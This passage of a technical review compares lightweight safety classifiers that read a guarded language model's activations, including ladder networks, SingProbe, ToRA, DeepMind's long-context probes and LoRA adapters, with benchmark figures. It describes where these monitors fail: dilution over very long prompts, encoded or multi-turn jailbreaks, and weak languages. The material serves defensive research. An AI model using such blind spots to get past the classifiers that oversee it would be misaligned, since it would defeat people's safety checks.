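The ladder network beat the small standalone classifier in all 16 comparisons, and the only important difference between the two is access to the backbone's activations. It also scored within 0.04 of the full-size classifier in every case. On the Qwen models it did slightly better than the full-size classifier on three of the four datasets, but that lead may be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues found training unstable on Mistral and Gemma, so they trained each classifier three times on those models and kept the best run, but they didn't do this for Qwen. ToxiGen's test set has only 452 examples. All the scores are in-domain, meaning each classifier was tested on the dataset it was trained on.

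The ladder network's average lead over the probe is 0.01 on ToxiGen, about 0.04 on Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, and 0.15 on SummEdits, which Krishna and colleagues call their most complex task. The difference in design may explain why the gap is widest on SummEdits. Hate speech and dangerous requests have recognisable topics, which a language model's activations are likely to reflect whatever task the model is doing. An error in a summary may be one changed name or number, and detecting it requires comparing the summary with the document. A single vector from the frozen model may not contain the result of that comparison, especially since the model was given no instruction to look for errors, because one would have interfered with its normal work. The ladder network can make the comparison with its own attention layers. It still depends on the backbone's activations, since the small standalone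 classifier also has attention and scored only about 0.6. The bottleneck layers read every backbone layer but have no attention, and on Mistral and Gemma their scores fall between those of the probe and the ladder network.

All three designs need less than 1% extra computation. For a text of 500 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B performs 7.17 trillion operations. The ladder network adds 55 billion (0.77%), the bottleneck layers add 13 billion (0.18%), and the probe adds 7,168, one multiplication and one addition for each of the 3,584 numbers in a single vector. The ladder network's measured delay was proportionally larger, at about 5%. With 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, it raised forward-pass time from 1.96 to 2.07 seconds. Krishna and colleagues had not optimised the code, and many small operations tend to keep a graphics card busy for longer than expected from their operation count.

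A ladder network also takes more work to prepare than a probe. Before training it on safety data, Krishna and colleagues trained it to imitate the base model's predictions, which took one and a half to two days on eight A100 graphics cards. Training it for each classification task then took a few hours, but a new base model would require repeating the whole procedure. They also used similar adapters to steer the guarded model towards safer answers.

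### Scoring a response while the model writes it

SingProbe applies the read-only design to every token of a response. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, Ant Group, 2026) describes versions for 29 open models. The probe takes activations from a lower, a middle and an upper layer of the guarded model and passes them through a single attention block and a linear layer. At each token, it produces eight scores for the intent of the prompt, one for harm in the response so far and one for hallucination.

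Training such a probe is awkward because most datasets label whole responses. If every token of an unsafe response is labeled "unsafe", the probe learns to flag harmless opening sentences. The Sing Team therefore gives more weight in the loss to tokens that already have a high predicted risk. In an unsafe response, this reduces the harmless opening's influence on training. In a safe response, the high-scoring tokens are false positives, so training corrects them most strongly. Because predictions are close to random at first, all tokens count equally until their scores differ. On Ling-3.0-flash, this method raised the average F1 on eight response benchmarks from 85.4% to 87.3%. A similar loss from Constitutional Classifiers++, which the team reimplemented, reached 86.5%. The best standalone classifier in the comparison, a Qwen3Guard model with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0%.

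The probe lengthened the time between tokens by 0.18% to 0.45%, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and up to 32 simultaneous requests. As in the Apple study, reading more layers helped mainly with detecting hallucination. Reading three layers instead of one raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.775 to 0.796 for hallucination, but only from 0.965 to 0.968 for harmful responses.

The probe's performance depends on the model it reads. When the Sing Team tested four classifiers on responses written by the guarded models themselves, SingProbe had the highest F1 on Ling-3.0-flash (65%, against 60% for the runner-up) and the lowest on the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny (47%, against 58% for the best). These figures measure agreement more than accuracy, because each classifier was scored against the majority vote of the other three. Still, they suggest that small models, the ones most likely to run on a phone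 or laptop, provide poorer features for a probe.

### ToRA: adapted layers on a shared cache

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) presents ToRA, a design for small models on a user's own device. ToRA puts LoRA adapters inside the upper layers but still reuses the guarded model's KV cache.

When a graphics card serves one user, it has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token, and it performs only about one operation per byte it reads. Most of its computing capacity sits idle while it waits for data. ToRA uses this idle capacity to run the classifier. The card applies each weight it reads to two vectors, one for the language model and one for the classifier, and the second vector takes almost no extra time.

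Zibakhsh and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. The lower 14 run once per token, and the classifier shares their output. It branches off just before the feed-forward network of the lowest adapted layer. From there upwards the current token has two vectors, one for the guarded model and one for the classifier. The classifier's vector passes through feed-forward networks with rank-8 adapters, while the attention matrices stay as they are. At each attention step, the classifier computes

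o = softmax( q [K ; k]ᵀ / √d ) [V ; v]

Here K and V are the keys and values that the guarded model has cached for all earlier tokens. The vectors q, k and v are the classifier's own query, key and value for the current token, and the semicolon means that k and v are appended to the cached ones. d is the length of a key, and o is the output of the attention step. The software discards k and v afterwards, so the classifier never builds a cache and attends to earlier tokens only through the unadapted model's keys and values.

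The same rule applies during training, so the adapters learn to work with the guarded model's keys and values. One forward pass of the frozen model supplies both the cache and the activations at the branching point, and training needs no backward pass through the lower layers. The system has 2.43 million trainable parameters. Each adapted feed-forward network has three matrices that convert between vectors of 1,024 and 3,072 numbers, so rank-8 adapters add 98,304 parameters per layer, or about 1.38 million across 14 layers. The head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units and accounts for the other 1.05 million.

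The training data came from seven public datasets, with about 110,000 labels for prompts and 102,000 for responses. To teach the classifier where harm begins, Zibakhsh and colleagues also labelled 128 random positions in each response. They used the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to find where harm began in unsafe responses. They compared ToRA with two classifiers, this same Qwen3Guard model and the Qwen3-0.6B version of SingProbe.

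| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, 8 response benchmarks | 81.4% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| Average F1, 9 prompt benchmarks | 86.3% | 84.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe responses detected, 5% false-alarm setting | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Median delay at this setting | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Unsafe responses detected, 1% false-alarm setting | 59.5% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
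| Added time per token, 2,000 tokens of context | 3.5% | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| Added memory, 8,000 tokens of context | 9 MiB | 2,049 MiB | 6 MiB |

ToRA had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream on 12 of the 17 benchmarks and detected nearly as many unsafe responses, at a small fraction of the added time. Its lead over SingProbe in streaming detection is less certain, because the two had different false positive rates. The team set each threshold on 1,703 safe responses from its own validation data, but on other safe responses from BeaverTails, the 5% setting produced false positive rates of 8.3% for ToRA and 4.8% for SingProbe. Linear interpolation between ToRA's results at the two settings gives a detection rate of about 71% at a 4.8% false positive rate on BeaverTails, roughly level with SingProbe, though ToRA's true detection rate there is probably somewhat higher. ToRA also had a higher average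 area under the precision-recall curve for complete responses, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, at 89.9 to SingProbe's 86.9. On SingStreamBench, the Sing Team's own streaming benchmark, SingProbe had the higher area under the ROC curve, at 0.986 to ToRA's 0.928.

SingProbe and ToRA also had different training data, so to isolate the effect of the adapters, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a probe on the three layers that SingProbe reads, using ToRA's data and placing labels only at the final tokens. The probe reached an F1 of 72.5% on responses and 81.3% on prompts. ToRA reached 81.5% and 86.7% under the same conditions, so adapting the layers gained 9 points on responses. The released SingProbe, which has an attention block and a different training method, scored 77.6% on the same benchmarks, so a better probe can recover about half of that gain. In LoRA-Guard, using an adapter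 improved much less over a head alone, but the backbones were larger and the test data resembled the training data.

Reusing the guarded model's cache did not reduce accuracy in the team's test. With adapters in all 28 layers, ToRA scored 81.4% on responses and 86.7% on prompts with the shared cache, and 81.2% and 86.5% with its own cache. The comparison covered only complete texts, not streaming. The adapters' rank also had little effect, with F1 on responses varying by less than a point between rank 4 and rank 32, although the team tried each rank only once.

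Adapting all 28 layers instead of 14 raised streaming detection by one percentage point, to 84.5%, but increased the extra computation from 41% to 84%. ToRA does this extra work, which a probe would avoid, using computing capacity that would otherwise be idle. This requires purpose-built code that reads each weight once for both vectors. Running the classifier separately on the same weights added about 51% to the time per token, and ordinary batching added 15% to 21%.

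The labels inside responses had the largest effect. Without them, ToRA detected only 19.9% of unsafe responses at the 5% setting, although its F1 on complete responses was about the same. A classifier trained only on final tokens hasn't learned what to output mid-sentence, so it can give safe text high scores there, and the threshold must then rise to keep false alarms at 5%. Finding exactly where the harm starts mainly made detection faster. In a single trial without the starting points from Qwen3Guard, ToRA still detected 85.0% of unsafe responses, but with a median delay of 25 tokens instead of 5.

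All the accuracy results come from one model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the streaming tests replayed existing responses instead of letting the model write new ones. The latency results cover only one user on one type of graphics card. A server that handles many users at once already applies each weight to many vectors, so it has less idle capacity for a classifier to use. The 86% figure for Qwen3Guard-Stream also assumes a chat model as small as the classifier. An 8-billion-parameter chat model on the same card would take roughly 13 times as long per token, so the same classifier would add well under 10%. Zibakhsh and colleagues also tested speed on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where ToRA with untrained adapters added about 3%.

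### What long inputs do to probes

A probe that reads every token must combine many numbers into one score, and the method it uses can fail on text much longer than the training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. They tested the probes on prompts that combined a request with large amounts of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

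| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
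| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails because a harmful request of 100 tokens has almost no influence on the mean of 900,000. An attention probe computes a weighted average that can give suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights must still sum to one. Suppose each harmful token gets about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The 100 harmful tokens then hold 99.7% of the total weight among 900 ordinary tokens, but only 25% among 900,000.

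The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average, so additional harmless text can't dilute the score. But each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold at random, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise a false alarm about 59% of the time. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) finds the same weakness in probes that monitor text as it arrives, where a single alarming word can trigger the classifier in a harmless conversation. Its method requires evidence from several segments of the text, which increased the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong existing probes.

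Kramár and colleagues chose, as a compromise for their further experiments, a probe that computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and had a false positive rate of 1.2%, which is still higher than most services could accept for every user. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The differences among the best probes are within the margin of error.

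Like longer inputs, attacks in which harmful intent emerged over several turns hurt the probes' accuracy. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these attacks, and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by combining the two. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini service.

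ToRA and SingProbe both flag a response as soon as one token scores above the threshold, which amounts to comparing the highest token score with the threshold. ToRA's training texts had at most 2,048 tokens. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on responses up to that length will probably give more on longer ones, so an operator would have to set it using texts as long as those the service produces.

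## Why a small adapter can be enough

LoRA-Guard's adapter has 0.17% as many parameters as its backbone, and a linear probe on the same backbone would have about 4,000. Three claims, if true, explain how so few trained parameters can produce a useful classifier. The first is that the frozen model's activations already separate much harmful text from harmless text. The second is that the task requires only a small further change, which a few numbers can describe. The third is that yes/no labels contain so little information that even a small adapter can store it. Researchers have tested the first claim on safety data, but most of the evidence for the other two comes from other tasks.

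### What the frozen activations already contain

A linear classifier can do little on its own, so if it scores well on a frozen model's activations, its success is due mostly to the activations. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) ran texts through several small models without asking the models to look for harm. They fitted a linear classifier with 897 parameters to the activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. With only five training examples, it reached an F1 of 82% on 1,700 test texts, matching GPT-4o, a far larger model. With more examples, classifiers on layers 5, 12 and 24 of the model's 24 layers each reached a best score of 95%, though those on middle layers needed the fewest examples.

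These scores probably overstate how well the activations separate harmful texts from harmless ones. All the harmful texts came from SALAD, and all the harmless ones came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A classifier can score well by recognising the style or typical length of each source, and this would also work on the test set because it has the same two sources. *Safe Transformer* (2026) reports near-perfect separation with a small trained module on a frozen 1-billion-parameter model, but its 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts also come from different datasets.

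Two other results from Sawtell and colleagues are harder to explain by the source of the texts. They trained a classifier to detect prompt injection, a user's attempt to override the operator's instructions to the model. Both classes came from one dataset, and the classifier reached an F1 of 98%, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. They also sorted the SALAD texts into 65 categories of harm, with "safe" as a 66th class. The Qwen classifier scored up to 73% and GPT-4o 44%. Half of the texts are safe, so if that half scored about 95%, the harmful categories averaged only about 50%. That is far better than chance with so many categories, but well below the score for separating safe from unsafe texts.

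Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, used activations from Mistral-7B to train classifiers on WildJailbreak, a dataset in which about half of the prompts are jailbreaks. They then tested the classifiers on exam questions from MMLU Redux, which are harmless and a different kind of text from the training data.

| Classifier | WildJailbreak prompts flagged | Exam questions let through |
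|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, prompted to judge safety | 84% | 98% |
| Small network on the last token's activations | 87% | 99% |
| Two transformer layers on all tokens' activations | 95% | 85% |

The last token's activations were enough to catch most harmful prompts. The transformer classifier, which had more capacity and more input, caught more of them but also flagged 15% of the exam questions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to WildJailbreak. Exam questions are an easy test, though, because few resemble a dangerous request. Harmless questions that do, such as how to get rid of wasps, would be a harder test.

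The "small" network in this comparison is much smaller than Mistral, but it has about 67 million parameters, five times as many as LoRA-Guard's adapter, because its hidden layer is four times as wide as the activation vector. The linear probes that the team trained on every layer are better evidence that little training is needed. From about layer 15 of Mistral's 32, these probes also detected unsafe prompts accurately, but the team tested them only on held-out WildJailbreak data.

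Mistral gave unsafe answers to about half of the WildJailbreak test prompts, although it recognised 84% of them as unsafe when asked. A chat model's activations can therefore contain information about harm even when it gives unsafe answers.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of harm in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. For each layer, they computed the direction along which the average safe and unsafe activations lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. They chose the layer with the best separation on 100 validation prompts and trained a linear probe on its activations, using 500 prompts, half of them unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for logistic regression on Llama-3.2-3B. PolyGuard is a benchmark whose prompts refer to written policies in eight domains.

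| Test data | Probe | Best standalone classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, finance | 99% | 88% |
| PolyGuard, data protection (GDPR) | 98% | 80% |
| PolyGuard, education | 93% | 79% |
| PolyGuard, social media (three subsets) | 80–83% | 70–72% |
| Prompt injection | 88% | 68% |
| ToxiGen | 75% | 67% |

The probes had an advantage because they trained on labels from each benchmark, while the standalone classifiers ran unmodified, so the differences between rows are more informative than the gap between probes and classifiers. With the same backbone and number of examples, the probe separates illicit financial requests almost perfectly but implicit hate speech only moderately.

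Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single direction can't fully capture implicit toxicity. But the linear probes in the Apple study had areas under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.98 on ToxiGen, which would normally allow an F1 well above 75%. Those probes used backbones of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the weak result in Ermellino and colleagues' study may reflect its smaller backbones or its 500 training examples more than any limit of linear classifiers.

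The paper also presents an experiment as evidence that the direction plays a causal role in the model. Ermellino and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the probe's weight vector w from the activations of unsafe prompts, and the same probe then almost always classified them as safe. The probe's score for activations h is w · h + b, so subtracting enough of w must lower it below any threshold. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the language model uses this direction when it writes an answer. A safety classifier doesn't need the model to use the direction, since the probe only has to predict the label.

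### How few numbers can describe the change

Where the frozen activations aren't good enough, training has to change them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers such a change needs. They wrote the model's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of all D pretrained weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that converts d numbers into D. Training starts at z = 0, which gives the original model, and adjusts only z. If d is 200, training can move the weights only along combinations of 200 directions chosen at random beforehand.

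The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives a satisfactory result, which Aghajanyan and colleagues defined as at least 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning gives an accuracy of 85%, the model has to reach 76.5%. To find the smallest d, they trained each model 100 times per task, with d ranging from 10 to 10,000. The next table shows their estimates for two yes/no tasks, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). In this version of the method, a few of the d numbers set how strongly each layer changes.

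| Model | MRPC, about 3,700 training examples | QQP, about 363,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has 355 million parameters, yet 207 numbers were enough for MRPC. Even fewer would probably be enough with well-chosen directions instead of random ones. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, and a comparison of many existing models on MRPC showed the same trend. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks during pretraining. It fell steadily for these tasks, although pretraining involved none of them, and it was higher for harder tasks throughout.

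The 90% criterion is too lenient for a safety classifier. If full fine-tuning is right 90% of the time, a model that is right 81% of the time passes, with almost twice as many errors. In these results, training a few hundred parameters achieves most of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, but the remaining gap matters to an operator who needs a false positive rate below 1%.

### Whether the change has low rank

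A change to the weights can have few trainable numbers without having low rank. If z is a single number, for example, P turns it into a multiple of one fixed random change to the weights. That change has only one trainable number, but in each weight matrix it almost certainly has full rank, because the columns of a random matrix are independent. Low intrinsic dimension inspired LoRA but did not imply that a low-rank adapter would work, so Hu and colleagues had to test rank directly.

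"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" tested adapters of several ranks on the query and value projections of GPT-3. The table gives their accuracy on MultiNLI, a classification task, and WikiSQL, a task that involves writing database queries.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 91.3% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| WikiSQL | 73.4% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 73.5% |

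As with ToRA, rank made almost no difference, given that repeated runs vary by about 0.1 points on MultiNLI and 0.5 on WikiSQL. A rank-1 adapter on GPT-3 still has 4.7 million parameters, because each adapted matrix gets 2 × 12,288 parameters and there are two such matrices in each of 96 layers.

Hu and colleagues also compared what adapters of different ranks had learned. In a middle layer of GPT-3, the strongest direction of a rank-8 adapter overlapped considerably with that of a rank-64 adapter, while most other directions did not. They concluded that the additional directions may contain mostly random noise.

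Hu and colleagues also measured how strongly a query projection W in the backbone already acts along the directions in which a rank-4 adapter changes it. W's strength along these directions was 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own four strongest. The adapter's strength along them was 6.91, about 20 times W's. The adapter had therefore greatly amplified features that the model already computed weakly. At rank 64, the factor was only about 2. If safety classification works the same way, an adapter mostly amplifies existing signals of harm and has to create few new ones.

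A trained adapter may use few directions partly because of how LoRA trains, as well as because the task is simple. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices whose sizes are its singular values. Its stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than the rank the developer chose, and suggests that this is because they are difficult to optimise.

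### Code and mathematics need more

The clearest evidence against low rank comes from harder tasks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate separately for each. After training on about 110,000 programming exercises, LoRA solved 35.8% of the test problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, while full fine-tuning solved 49.7%. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA solved 22.4% even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

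Biderman and colleagues also computed the difference between the weights before and after full fine-tuning. Its rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. This alone doesn't prove that the task needs a high rank, because full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the change, and many small, unimportant adjustments can raise it. Stronger evidence is that accuracy on code rose with every increase in the adapter's rank.

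How much this matters for a safety classifier depends on its output. Giving one verdict on text that the backbone can usually read already is easier than writing a program, which requires hundreds of tokens to fit together and conventions that are rare in ordinary text. Biderman and colleagues note that the tasks used to support the low-rank hypothesis were much easier than theirs. They also found that low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality when trained on a mixed set of instructions. Their results give little reason to expect a low-rank adapter to fail at a yes/no verdict, but it may fall short when the classifier also writes out its reasoning.

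LoRA also usually damaged the model's existing abilities less than full fine-tuning did. After training on the programming exercises, the model averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science with LoRA at rank 64, and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. A safety classifier needs general knowledge to judge requests on topics missing from its training data, so such losses could make it less accurate on those requests.

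### Equal accuracy can hide different solutions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested a case closer to safety classification in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They trained the encoder RoBERTa-base on six text classification tasks with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the two methods reached equivalent accuracy. They then split the weight matrices from before and after training into rank-1 parts and compared them.

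Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest directions in the original matrices, but LoRA added strong new directions unlike any of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. A direction in the trained matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every direction in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. In RoBERTa, LoRA consistently produced intruders at ranks up to 16, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. A low-rank adapter has to fit its whole effect into a few directions, which may be why some of them become so strong.

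The intruders measurably weakened the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Shrinking them after training restored much of that ability and barely lowered the model's task score. LoRA still preserved the ability better than full fine-tuning in most of the experiments. With other choices of learning rate and α, LoRA reached nearly the same task accuracy but lost more of the ability than full fine-tuning did.

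This objection applies more directly to binary classification than the results on code do, because it holds even when a small adapter scores as well as full fine-tuning. A developer can't determine from test accuracy on familiar data which adapter has kept more of the backbone's general ability. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting as worse prediction of ordinary text, and did not test how well safety classifiers handle new kinds of prompts. In LoRA-Guard, forgetting would affect only the guard path.

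### How much information the labels contain

A yes/no label contains at most one bit of information. LoRA-Guard learned from 24,672 pairs of prompts and responses with 15 such labels each, so its labels contain at most

24,672 × 15 = 370,080 bits

The true amount of information is lower. The safe/unsafe label follows from the 14 category labels, which leaves 345,408 bits. Labels for rare categories contain less than one bit each, because "no" is nearly always right. A category that applies to 2% of pairs contributes about 0.14 bits per pair. Even at the upper bound, the adapter's 13.6 million parameters amount to about 37 per label.

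*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, makes this kind of argument. It cites earlier research in which neural networks stored about two bits per parameter after long training on synthetic facts. At that rate, LoRA-Guard's adapter could hold about 27 million bits, more than 70 times the upper bound for its labels.

The company tested the idea on reinforcement learning, in which the model receives one reward for each complete answer. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per reward, training supplied about 320,000 bits, close to the figure for LoRA-Guard. A rank-1 adapter on all of the model's weight matrices, with about 3 million parameters, performed as well as full fine-tuning.

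Ordinary fine-tuning on text supplies far more information, roughly one bit for every token the model learns to predict. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instructions and worked reasoning, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first but then fell behind, and they fell behind sooner at lower ranks.

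By this measure, the format of a classifier's output matters more than the number of categories. Bramhecha and colleagues trained IndicGuard to report whether the prompt and the response are each safe and which of 23 categories apply. These labels contain at most 25 bits per example. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning for prompt safety, trains some of its classifiers on written reasons of up to 48 tokens. At one bit per token, such a reason could contain nearly 50 times as much information as the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

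A LoRA adapter with enough capacity to store the information in its training data may still not match full fine-tuning. The programming exercises that Biderman and colleagues used contain 73 million tokens, or roughly 73 million bits at about one bit per token. Their rank-16 adapter had about 40 million parameters, enough to store 80 million bits at two bits per parameter, yet it performed worse than higher-rank adapters from the first pass through the data. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it can't yet use its estimates to predict exactly when LoRA will match full fine-tuning.

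Thinking Machines also found two problems that extra capacity doesn't solve. LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's when each training step used a large batch of examples, regardless of rank. And adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward networks with about the same number of parameters. LoRA-Guard adapts only attention matrices, and Hu and colleagues did not test the feed-forward networks, so LoRA-Guard's adapters may be in a less effective place. But none of the Thinking Machines experiments trained a classifier.

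### Why room for the labels is not enough

The count of bits rules out too little capacity as a reason for an adapter to fail, but it doesn't establish whether the adapter will learn a rule that applies to other text. With 37 parameters per label, an adapter could in principle memorise every training label and learn nothing about harm. It would then score perfectly on the training data and fail on new prompts.

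A classifier too small to memorise its labels must have found some regularity, but it may be the wrong one. At an estimated two bits per parameter, the 897 parameters that Sawtell and colleagues trained could hold about 1,800 bits. Their largest training sets had 3,000 texts, roughly half of them harmful, so the labels contained about 3,000 bits. The classifier could not have stored them all, and it did well on unseen texts from the same two sources, SALAD and LMSYS-Chat-1M. However, it could have learned to tell the sources apart rather than to detect harm, and the capacity estimate cannot show which it learned.

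For generalisation, fewer trainable numbers can be an advantage. Aghajanyan and colleagues derived a bound of the form

test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

where d is the number of trainable values in z and m is the number of training examples. The O hides a constant factor. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. Putting LoRA-Guard's numbers into the same expression gives √(13,631,488/24,672), or about 23, which says nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Strictly, the bound covers only models trained through a fixed random P, so it doesn't apply to LoRA at all. The comparison does show that "small" next to 8 billion parameters can still be large next to the training set.

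An adapter with more parameters than training labels can generalise only if training finds a useful rule before the adapter memorises exceptions. Useful features in the backbone make finding such a rule first more likely, but LoRA-Guard still did poorly on data from another source.

### Text for which the backbone lacks the features

Encoded text is a hard case because a classifier can't judge a request that its backbone can't read. *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen et al., 2024) points out that capable chat models can process some encoded text that gets past simple filters. A separate classifier with a small backbone may therefore miss a request that the larger model it guards understands. More adapter parameters would help little, because labels only mark text as harmful and don't show how to decode it.

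Wu and colleagues avoid this mismatch in reading ability by using the guarded model's own activations. Their classifiers have one to three layers and between 8,000 and 4.7 million parameters. The inputs are the activations from when the model produces its first and last output tokens. The activations at the first output token may not yet contain the decoded meaning, since a model can also decode it while generating the output. In addition to using the frozen features, Wu and colleagues added adversarially rewritten prompts to the training data.

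When a language is rare in the pretraining data, the model's activations separate harmful from harmless text less well, and a small change to the model may no longer be enough. Hu and colleagues argued in a thought experiment that if a task were in a different language from the pretraining data, retraining the whole model could certainly outperform LoRA with a small rank. Intrinsic dimension also falls during pretraining, and even a large model resembles one early in training when it handles a language it has hardly seen, so adapting it to that language may take a larger change.

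Ermellino and colleagues trained separate probes for 16 languages, with 200 examples each. On Llama-3.2-3B, logistic regression reached an F1 of 84% in German and 82% in Spanish, but 76% in Russian and 75% in Arabic. On Qwen2-1.5B, it reached 78% in Chinese, but only 63% in Hindi and 62% in Czech. If half of the test prompts were harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would score 67%. The ranking of languages differs between the backbones, so the languages and test prompts alone can't explain the differences in scores. All of these languages have far more text online than most of the world's languages, for which the scores would probably be lower.

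Harm can also depend on a fact that the backbone never learned, such as the effects of a new drug or the current meaning of a slang term. An adapter has room for many such facts. A list of 10,000 drugs at 100 bits each would take up a million bits, a small part of the 27 million that LoRA-Guard's adapter might hold. But a prompt about one new drug, labelled harmful, can teach the classifier only about that drug and not the next one, because the backbone has no feature that the two names share. A developer would have to label examples for each drug or put a description of it in the classifier's input. A probe on the guarded model can use such a description only if the guarded model also receives it.

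## When backbone weights are tuned as well

If a classifier is still too weak with a small adapter, its developer can tune the backbone's weights. Partial retraining updates a copy of the last few layers, and full fine-tuning updates every weight. The table lists the options for a classifier that guards Llama-3.1-8B, ordered by how many parameters they train. Each layer of this model has about 218 million weights. The last column again counts two operations per weight per token.

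| What training changes | Trained parameters | Layers whose activations the classifier can reuse | Extra weights to store | Extra operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear head | about 4,000 | all 32 | 8 kilobytes | about 8,000 |
| LoRA adapters in every layer (LoRA-Guard) | 13.6 million | none | 27 megabytes | 14 billion |
| The last layer | 218 million | 31 | 0.4 gigabytes | 0.4 billion |
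| The last 16 layers | 3.5 billion | 16 | 7 gigabytes | 7 billion |
| All weights | 8 billion | none | 16 gigabytes | 14 billion |

As with adapters, a classifier can reuse the guarded model's activations only from the layers below the lowest layer that training changed. The extra computation needed to run the classifier therefore depends mostly on how low that layer is, and very little on how many parameters changed. Retraining the last layer changes 16 times as many parameters as LoRA-Guard's adapter does, but adds only about 3% as much computation when the classifier runs. Training the last layer also takes little computation, because the backward pass stops there.

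### One retrained layer against separate models

In their 2025 study of representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested partial retraining on a large chat model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The classifier had to recognise prompts seeking information about making biological weapons. Training the chat model itself to do this could have affected its answers and made it harder to patch, whereas retraining a copy of its last layers leaves the chat model unchanged.

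Cunningham and colleagues retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers in a single pass through about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models generated all the prompts from a written list of permitted and restricted content, and the team then disguised some, for instance by translating or encoding them. The team added an instruction after each prompt to say whether the text was harmful, and trained the layers to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not".

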